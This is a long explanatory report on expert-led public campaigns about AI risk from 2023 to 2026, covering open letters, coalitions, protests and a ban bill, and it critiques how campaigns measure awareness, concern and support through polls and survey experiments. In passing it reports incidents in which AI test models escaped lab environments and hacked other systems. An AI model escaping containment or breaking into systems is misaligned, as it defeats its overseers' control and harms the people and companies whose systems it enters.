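# How expert-led public awareness campaigns on AI risk build and keep public support

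## What the campaigns are and how they developed

Expert-led campaigns on AI risk are organised efforts to change public opinion about artificial intelligence that rely on the authority of specialists, whoever funds or runs them. Their organisers want the public to see advanced AI as dangerous and governments to act on that view. The first to make headlines around the world was an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. By the end of 2026, campaigners had added a petition with more than 100,000 signatures, paid advertising, street protests in the United States and Britain, and a bill in Congress.

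Two terms recur in nearly everything the campaigners publish. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the definition varies even within a single campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's press contact, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, set a lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks", under which a ban would apply sooner.

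In the study of persuasion, framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, such as jobs, children or extinction. The messenger is the person or body that the audience sees as the source of a message, and is often different from the organiser. For example, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, signs a letter that a non-profit drafted, newspaper readers see him as the source and may never notice the non-profit.

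### Who organises them

Scientists sometimes act together under their own names. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. They made technical demands, calling for developers to keep frontier models physically cut off from outside networks at first, and for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents.

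Non-profit groups do most of the organising. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff and produced three of the four statements in the history below. The Center for AI Safety, which is smaller and newer, produced the other. The non-profits write or negotiate the text, collect signatures and deal with the press, while the scientists who sign provide much of the credibility.

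Company insiders are an awkward case because they know the technology from within and also profit from it. In September 2026, around the time of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly supported slower development, according to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026). On 22 November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed but objected that Wang offered no remedy and did not say Meta would slow down. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI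 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Finally, media creators and broad coalitions claim no expertise of their own and cite people who have it. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have carried the issue to conservative audiences. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" (quoted in KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also runs the Future of Life Institute, so these kinds of organiser overlap.

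### From a six-month pause to a coalition platform

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. OpenAI had written that at some point the leading developers might need to limit the growth of computing power, and the institute replied in the letter, "That point is now."

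Readers thought the letter asked for more than it did. Nine days after its publication, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not calling for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. The labs did not pause, though the letter's page shows 31,810 signatures from AI researchers, executives and many members of the public. Elon Musk became the best-known signatory.

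On 30 May, ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DailyAI (2023) counted 350 signatories at launch, about a hundredth of the pause letter's eventual total. However, the centre confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

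The May statement ranks AI risk as a priority but doesn't specify who should act, what they should do or by when, which is probably why Altman could sign it while his company carried on as before. It names extinction as the only risk from AI, whereas the earlier pause letter had also raised propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control.

The institute issued more letters over the next two years. In October 2023, it and the youth group Encode Justice called for three specific US policies in a joint letter. Another letter, with The Elders, a group of former statesmen, drew 2,672 signatories in February 2024. It listed AI as one of several threats, alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

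The institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), although the institute's website attaches other dates to the text and the press release. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement names no body to judge either condition and sets no threshold for "broad" or "strong". In the launch release, which had a headline about a prohibition, the Berkeley computer scientist and signatory Stuart Russell said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

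Counts of the signatures differ. The statement's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015. The two counts may date from different months. The more important change since May 2023 was in who the prominent signatories were. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Bannon and Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hardin listed no head of a leading AI company among the notable signatories. Signatures from such executives had made the news in 2023, but the campaign was now describing their companies as the problem.

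The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed on 4 March 2026, shortly after the institute launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. A coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, the danger of monopoly, family life and childhood, personal freedom and privacy, and the liability of AI companies. (An AFP report in Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), gives the number as 34.) The principles range from off-switches and labels on AI-generated content to tests of chatbots for suicide risk and criminal penalties for some executives.

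One of the 33 principles repeats the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. The word "extinction" does not appear in the principles or in the preamble, which focuses on jobs, childhood, faith and self-government.

Organisations now signed alongside individuals. They included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the parents' group Parents RISE!. Hardin named some of the individual endorsers and counted "over 100 others", but the launch had no public signature total to compare with the earlier ones. Seeking such broad support makes a text less precise. Project Liberty Institute endorsed this one while noting that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

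Over three years, campaigners changed both what they asked for and whom they asked. In March 2023 they asked the labs to stop for a fixed time. In May they asked the world in general to take the danger seriously. Only governments could enforce the prohibition they called for in 2025. The 2026 declaration is closer to a party platform, with demands that could appeal to, for example, a union organiser who has never thought about superintelligence. The experts themselves disagree about whether the later demands are better.

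Legislators then changed the demand again. On 15 September 2026, the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders promised nearly 300 people a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WBOI's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). That month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines a stricter version of the 2025 prohibition with a pause like the one proposed in 2023, which would halt advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level agency.

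Most of the new activity since October has been street protests. On 20 October Irreplaceable staged the "Freeze AI Now" walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses. On 14 November Stop The AI Race rallied outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to ask for a US–China treaty against superintelligence, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were to meet in Shenzhen; the group had announced rallies in about 20 cities, according to an AFP report in Enikos, *«Stop The AI Race»*. A week later hundreds marched through London with Pause AI UK, which had drawn more than 300 in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. In early December the Future of Life Institute still listed the Assembly and the declaration among its recent projects and showed no newer statement.

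### How a statement could become a law

Campaigners use the phrase "theory of change" for how they expect their work to have an effect. Here the theory has five steps: experts make a statement, the news media cover it, the public grows more concerned, that concern puts pressure on politicians, and politicians adopt a policy. With the pause letter, campaigners tried to influence the labs directly, without the steps in between. The later statements depend on all five steps, and any step can fail.

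The campaigns start with experts, who may keep quiet about a private fear of extinction if their colleagues would think it eccentric. The Center for AI Safety wrote that such concerns "can be difficult to voice" and that it wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that people know serious experts are worried and know that everyone else knows it too. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, its announcement of May 2023, it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without ridicule. A list of signatories can do this only if it looks representative, because an audience that notices who is missing learns that experts are divided. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed in 2023, but Meta's did not. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter either; he attributes the recent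 security incidents to poor engineering.

News coverage has been the easiest part of the process to get and the hardest to control. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) recalled headlines around the world. But reporters can cover the signatories instead of the claim. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) continued with a question about whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Celebrity signatories cause a milder version of this problem. In October 2025, Bloomberg's headline put Prince Harry ahead of Hinton, though the story was about a statement that makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban.

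The campaigns' own polls cannot show whether coverage makes people more worried. The institute reported that 64% of Americans in its October 2025 poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 69% supported a prohibition until someone proves it safe. The campaigners chose the questions, which differed between the two polls, and neither poll compared people who saw the campaign with people who did not. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, also overstated the results when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% had supported the current state of unregulated development. People who reject the status quo, or have no opinion of it, have not thereby endorsed any position on superintelligence. Events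 can also worry people, and the Assembly met after a summer in which AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other systems.

Campaigns then have to turn concern into pressure, and far fewer people apply pressure than express concern. Ekō told supporters in its petition for the declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), that their names would give lawmakers "a political mandate". Signing takes a minute, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office for the October walkout, and about 150 came to the November rally. Some of the October placards read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", which is a different grievance about AI. People applying pressure can also want conflicting policies. At the Assembly, Sanders hoped for a treaty with China, and Bannon, who spoke directly after him, wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories.

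Politicians under public pressure may still respond with smaller measures than campaigners want. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and that companies should police safety themselves. In the week of the Assembly, the House planned a vote on a bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, which WBOI called a nod to voters' angst. In September, Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and six technology companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement, according to CNA. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. On 22 November, Sanders was still urging the new Democratic majority in Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

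## Setting the aim and measuring whether it is reached

Before an expert's warning leads to a vote in Congress, members of the public have to do several separate things. They have to learn that some scientists think advanced AI is dangerous. Some may learn this and not worry, and others may worry but still care more about paying rent. Few of the people who rank AI as a top concern will ever call a senator's office.

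A campaign can have five distinct aims. Awareness is whether people know of a risk, which pollsters test by what people mention or recognise. Concern is how worried people say they are about it. Salience is how high they rank it among the problems they care about. Support is agreement with a stated policy, such as regulation, a pause or a treaty. Mobilisation is action, such as signing a petition, donating, marching, writing to a representative or voting on the issue.

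Awareness and concern are easy to confuse. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI and, separately, how they felt about it. In the median country, 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, and 34% were more concerned than excited. The two figures match by coincidence, since a person can read about AI every day and be excited by it. Pew also asked about AI in general, so someone who knew a lot about chatbots but had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI would count as having heard a lot.

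### Support without salience

In April 2023, weeks after the pause letter, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and adjusted the results to match the national population. It estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support for a pause on some AI research stood at 51%, with 25% against. Yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Respondents also chose the likeliest cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI, the lowest share for any named cause, against 42% for nuclear war. (Each person had only one choice, so AI could have been the runner-up in many people's minds without anyone knowing.)

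In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after two years of headlines about AI, respondents still ranked it as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It also cites various polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want campaigns to aim at salience, meaning how important people consider an issue compared with others, because elites and institutions mostly settle policy among themselves when an issue ranks low with voters.

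The Seismic Foundation had described the same survey more optimistically four months earlier. Its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), said the public was "ready to mobilize" and described five groups close to taking civic action. A survey can identify likely activists, but showing that they mobilised requires counting what they later did.

Support remained high in 2026. In September, nearly two-thirds of US voters wanted government regulation of AI, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations and thought the government was taking the risks too lightly.

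Salience is harder to measure because pollsters ask about it in different ways. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) tracks answers to the open question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The poll behind *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) asked 3,008 registered voters to name their top two issues. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. An AP-NORC poll on priorities for Congress, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) both came out shortly before the November midterms.

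| What people had to say about AI | Source | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| It is the country's most important problem, in their own words | Gallup, April to September 2026 | 1% or less |
| It is one of their top two issues | Jain, May and June 2026 | 6% |
| It is among their top concerns for the next five years | GZERO Media, June 2026 | just over a third |
| New laws on it should be a high priority for Congress | National Herald, October 2026 | about 40% |
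| It is very important to their vote | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% |

A campaigner could quote the top or the bottom of this table and be telling the truth. Voters in Pew's poll could call as many issues very important as they liked, and 84% said it of the economy. To appear in Gallup's figures, a person has to think of AI without help and put it ahead of nearly everything else. (Gallup's closest category is "advancement of computers/technology", so even the 1% may include other complaints.)

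An issue's rank is harder to inflate than its percentage. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew's poll and 29th of 39 in polling that Gizmodo reported in April 2026, though in the latter its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue. The Public First survey is the outlier, with AI ranked ahead of immigration and energy security, perhaps because people were thinking about the next five years instead of their current bills.

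Jain's figures also show that concern and salience are only loosely connected. Of the voters polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. Since 6% of voters put AI in their top two, roughly two-thirds of that group must have done so for reasons other than likely extinction. Rounding makes the split approximate, but a campaign about extinction can't assume that the voters who care most about AI support it.

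Data centres are probably part of the explanation. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters. In Pew's October poll, 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby. CBS traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to address.

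### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, the share of Americans who believed AI might wipe out humanity varied with the question pollsters asked. A YouGov poll that set no time limit found that 17% thought it very likely and 27% somewhat likely, or 44% together. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely. For the next ten years, the figure was 9%. All of these are fair questions, and a campaign could report any of the answers as "the share of Americans who fear extinction".

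The way a survey describes AI can also sway people's answers. Monmouth University's interviewers described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans said they expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities left that phrase out and offered more answer choices, and 48% said they expected more good than harm. It suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile, though it could not be sure this caused the difference.

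Rethink Priorities tried to remove another kind of nudge from a YouGov question on the pause letter. The question had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, so respondents could easily guess which answer sounded sensible. Rethink Priorities instead wrote that "some" leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. It found 51% support, compared with 58–61% across YouGov's versions. The opposing view can't explain the whole gap, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still got 60% support.

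Comparing results from different pollsters is risky even when the wording barely changes. Monmouth found 55% in favour of an FDA-style regulator for AI in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April with nearly the same question. A campaign could not safely credit the 15-point difference to the pause letter, which came out between the two polls, because it might equally come from the release of GPT-4 or from how each pollster recruits people. To measure a change, a campaign needs to ask the same question each time, of people recruited from the same source.

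Questions that ask whether people agree with a statement are biased, because some respondents agree with almost anything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" They found strong support in every country, but the question didn't make respondents weigh regulation against anything else. They also ran an experiment in which people had to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations, so nobody could agree with everything. People still favoured rules that put safety ahead of innovation, by 12 percentage points. When the same people rated the proposals one at a time, they gave even the less popular kinds a mark above the middle of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg take that as a sign of broad support for regulation, but a habit of agreeing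 would produce the same pattern.

People may also understate their fear of extinction to avoid sounding unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid sounding naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have understated their own fears or guessed badly about other people's, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which. It also warned of pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot about a subject they have never considered.

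### Asking people whether a message worked

Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, ran a small pilot study to see whether short texts could change minds. Of the 100 American participants, 20 were friends and family and 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read one of four texts about the dangers of AI, for about three minutes on average, then answered two multiple-choice questions on how it had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Overall, 79% reported more concern, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% reported more support for regulation. Wilson concluded that public perceptions of AI risk are "highly tractable".

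The pilot is weak evidence for that. Wilson did not measure participants' concern before the reading, so they had to estimate the change from memory. People who have just read a warning and are asked whether it worried them can guess the hoped-for answer, and a friend of the author has an extra reason to give it. Researchers call the resulting bias a demand effect. Nobody in the study read an unrelated text, so we cannot know how many people would have reported more concern anyway. Participants also answered straight after reading, and the effect may have faded within a few hours.

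Wilson assigned people to the four texts at random, so the texts can be compared fairly. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest for added concern (1.88 on Wilson's points scale), and an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally scored lowest (1.24). But the pilot had only 25 readers per text, and differences this large would appear about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. Wilson also wrongly cited an effect size, Cohen's f of 0.228, as proof that the reading had a moderate impact on concern. The figure describes how far apart the four texts' average scores were, and it follows arithmetically from the same inconclusive test. It does not show how reading a text compares with not reading one.

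A pre-post study improves on this design by questioning the same people before and after a message, so nobody has to remember an earlier opinion. It usually still lacks a comparison group. If a chatbot scandal breaks between the two rounds, the researchers will credit the message with the effect of the news. Respondents who answered questions about extinction in the first round also know what the study is about by the second. Campaigners often run such studies at their own talks and screenings. The audience at these events is already interested in the subject, and those who find the event tedious leave before the second questionnaire. A large shift among those who stay is therefore weak evidence of how the message would affect people who would never have attended.

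In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Wilson could have turned the pilot into one by adding a group that read about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, and by asking "How concerned are you about AI?" without mentioning the text. News events and faulty memories would then affect all the groups alike, and any difference between them beyond chance would come from the messages.

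The main weakness of survey experiments is that they are unlike ordinary life. Paid respondents will read to the end of a text that most people would scroll past. Demand effects also remain, because people who have just read a warning about AI can guess the researchers' purpose more easily than people who have just read about an unrelated subject. Researchers can reduce demand effects by waiting a few weeks and then asking the AI questions as part of a longer survey about many subjects. Waiting also lets them test whether the warning's effect lasts.

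### Reading a repeated poll

Repeated polls avoid demand effects of this kind because nobody shows the respondents a message. The best-known series on awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list, in their own words, the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts respondents as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers". An answer of "technology" does not count. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

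The main strength of this method is its open-ended question, which gives respondents no hint that the survey is about AI. But who counts as aware depends on how the answers are scored. In April 2023, the Observatory reported 12% and Rethink Priorities reported 4%, both using respondents recruited through Prolific. The Observatory counted anyone who put AI in their top three, while Rethink Priorities counted only those who put it first.

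The Observatory surveyed 300 people. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of people. With p = 0.24 and n = 300, this gives 0.048, or about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 19% to 29%. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, has a margin of 2.2 points. Because of the square root, nearly seven times as many people cut the maximum margin only from 5.7 points to 2.2.

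The margin of error for a change between two polls is wider than for a single poll, because both polls contain error. If each of the Observatory's surveys had 300 respondents, the rise from 7% to 24% is 17 points, give or take about 6, which is too large a rise for chance to explain. The rise from 12% to 15% is 3 points, give or take 5.5, so a campaign with only those two surveys couldn't tell whether awareness had risen in the year after the extinction statement.

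These calculations account only for random sampling error. People who sign up to Prolific may differ from other Americans in ways that no formula corrects. It is unclear which way this skews the result, since Rethink Priorities found that infrequent internet users tended to be more worried about AI. The Observatory's author calls the method rough, admits that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. Readers also objected that someone can know the warnings well and still rank three other dangers higher. The author accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, because very few people seriously fear three other causes of extinction.

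Even a solid rise doesn't show what caused it. The series began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and since then Americans could have learned about AI from films, news stories and their own use of chatbots, as well as from open letters.

One reader told the Observatory that if a quarter of Americans name AI as a top extinction risk, the work of raising awareness is nearly done and campaigners should recognise a victory. The author disagreed, writing "We're not there yet", because majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. They reached different conclusions because the reader was judging the campaign by awareness and the author by support. Organisers can avoid this argument by writing down the aim and the target figure before the launch.

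### How many people a test needs

Suppose a campaign has a video that might raise support for a ban on superintelligence from 50% to 53%. Three points would be a respectable result for one video, and the campaign wants to find out with a survey experiment. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real one. For shares near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

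(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The campaign needs about 8,700 people in total, half of them in a comparison group. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 Prolific respondents, or about $1.57 each. At that price, the test would cost nearly $14,000.

Small tests can detect only very large effects. With 300 people per group, a campaign can reliably detect a shift only if it is about 11 points or more. With Wilson's 25 readers per text, two texts would have to differ by nearly 40 points. Because the formula squares the size of the shift, a campaign that expects a shift of 1.5 points instead of 3 needs four times as many people. Researchers can somewhat reduce the number of people needed by asking for opinions before the message as well as after it, since people's earlier answers account for much of the variation in their later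 ones.

A tiny sample can also make a campaign overconfident. If an organiser tests ten slogans on 50 people each, one of them will probably score well by luck and then do worse when the campaign prints it on billboards.

### Regional trials and counts of action

A regional advertising trial tests a campaign in ordinary conditions. The organisers show the adverts in some randomly chosen towns or media markets, then poll residents there and in the others. Nobody has to watch the advert to the end, and the pollster need not mention it, so respondents have little reason to connect the poll with the advert.

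Trials that run adverts in some towns and not others need very large samples, because most residents never notice the advert. If a third of them notice it and it moves those people by 3 points, opinion across the town moves by only 1 point. Detecting a 1-point shift would take nine times as many respondents as detecting a 3-point shift, or around 39,000 in each group. Residents of one town also share the same newspapers, employers and local disputes, so polling another thousand of them adds less information than polling a thousand people in new towns. With two towns in each group, a dispute over a data centre in one of them could affect opinion much more than the adverts do. Online adverts and national news also reach the comparison towns.

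Records of behaviour cost less than polls and measure mobilisation directly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people ever searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Campaigns can also count calls to legislators, donations and signatures by area, and compare towns that had adverts with those that didn't.

Petition totals alone are weak evidence that a campaign has persuaded people. Organisers know who signed but seldom know how many people saw the petition and declined. Totals grow with the size of the mailing list and the time the page stays open, and most signers probably agreed already. The long list of names under the pause letter therefore cannot show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

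A campaign can learn more from its signatories by running an experiment on them. It might email a random half of its mailing list asking them to phone their representative, send the other half nothing, and count how many in each half call. The result could not show whether the same email would prompt calls from people who had not already joined a list about AI.

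## Choosing who delivers the warning

Few people can check a claim about superintelligence for themselves, so they have to judge the person making it. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* similarly argues that most people can't evaluate a vaccine's clinical trial, so they rely on their confidence in the institutions that develop, sell and regulate vaccines. A messenger can earn credibility by knowing the subject, by having nothing to gain, by speaking against their own interest or by resembling the audience, but hardly anyone does all four. The researchers who know most about the newest AI models, for example, work for the companies that sell them. A parent suing a chatbot company over a child's death speaks from experience about chatbots but probably has no special knowledge of superintelligence.

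### How Americans rate AI scientists

Independent scientists have the advantage of knowing the subject and having no product to sell, but Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, analysed surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran from 2023 to 2025 with a nationally representative panel of US adults. Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5, covering whether scientists are credible, unbiased and prudent, whether they correct their errors, and whether their work benefits people. The centre asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023, and asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people).

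| Average rating (higher is more favourable) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute AI scientists' poor overall rating mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, and AI scientists did score lowest on this in both years. But that belief is only part of the explanation, because in 2025 the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly wider on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52). Familiarity with AI did not improve the overall rating, which did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025.

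These results are a problem for a campaign whose authority comes from AI scientists, but they don't show that the public will reject its warnings. Someone who thinks AI research has harmful side effects already agrees with part of what Geoffrey Hinton says. Their trust in him may depend on whether they see him as a critic of the industry or as one of the people who caused the problem. In *AI's PR is in the toilet*, the conservative outlet Blaze Media listed his estimate of the risk of extinction alongside those of Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and then referred to "the builders of a technology", though Hinton had left Google three years earlier so that he could speak freely.

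The trustworthiness score of 2.97 is also almost at the midpoint of the scale, so the average American is closer to undecided than hostile. In the 2024 survey, 28% agreed that AI scientists were trustworthy, compared with 59% for scientists in general, according to Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped*. Only 15% agreed that AI scientists shared their values.

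AI scientists do have one advantage over climate scientists, in that liberals and conservatives rate them almost equally. On the five-point scale, the two groups' overall ratings differed by 1.32 points for climate scientists and by 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The last of these surveys predates the political arguments of 2026, so a campaign should check that the gap is still small before relying on it.

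A campaign can therefore use AI scientists for claims about what the technology might do, where their competence counts, and other people to explain why it matters. It should also say who the scientists are. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a study of scientists' credibility, notes that Americans generally cannot name a living scientist, so most readers will learn more from "Nobel laureate who left Google" than from Hinton's name. A campaign also needs to be careful about calling a scientist independent. Dawn Song, who signed the employees' letter described below, is both a Berkeley professor and a vice-president at Meta.

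### The insiders who spoke out in 2026

Speaking publicly used to be risky for company staff. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, and six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill.

Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) under their own names. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included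 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders, and Amodei himself. The list had grown from 1,171 names to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter asked only for preparation, avoided the word "pause" and left the existential threat implicit. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised these choices because they let people with different views sign. He also took the letter as proof that many employees were terrified, but the signatories' own comments support a weaker conclusion. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good and signed because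 a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. A campaign can accurately say that over a thousand insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that all of them fear extinction.

Signing was also safer than in 2024, because an employee who signs the same text as the chief executive is hardly defying the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, although Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

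Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, took a bigger personal risk when he announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He added that the post was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear in private. The post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026), though a view only shows that the post appeared on someone's screen.

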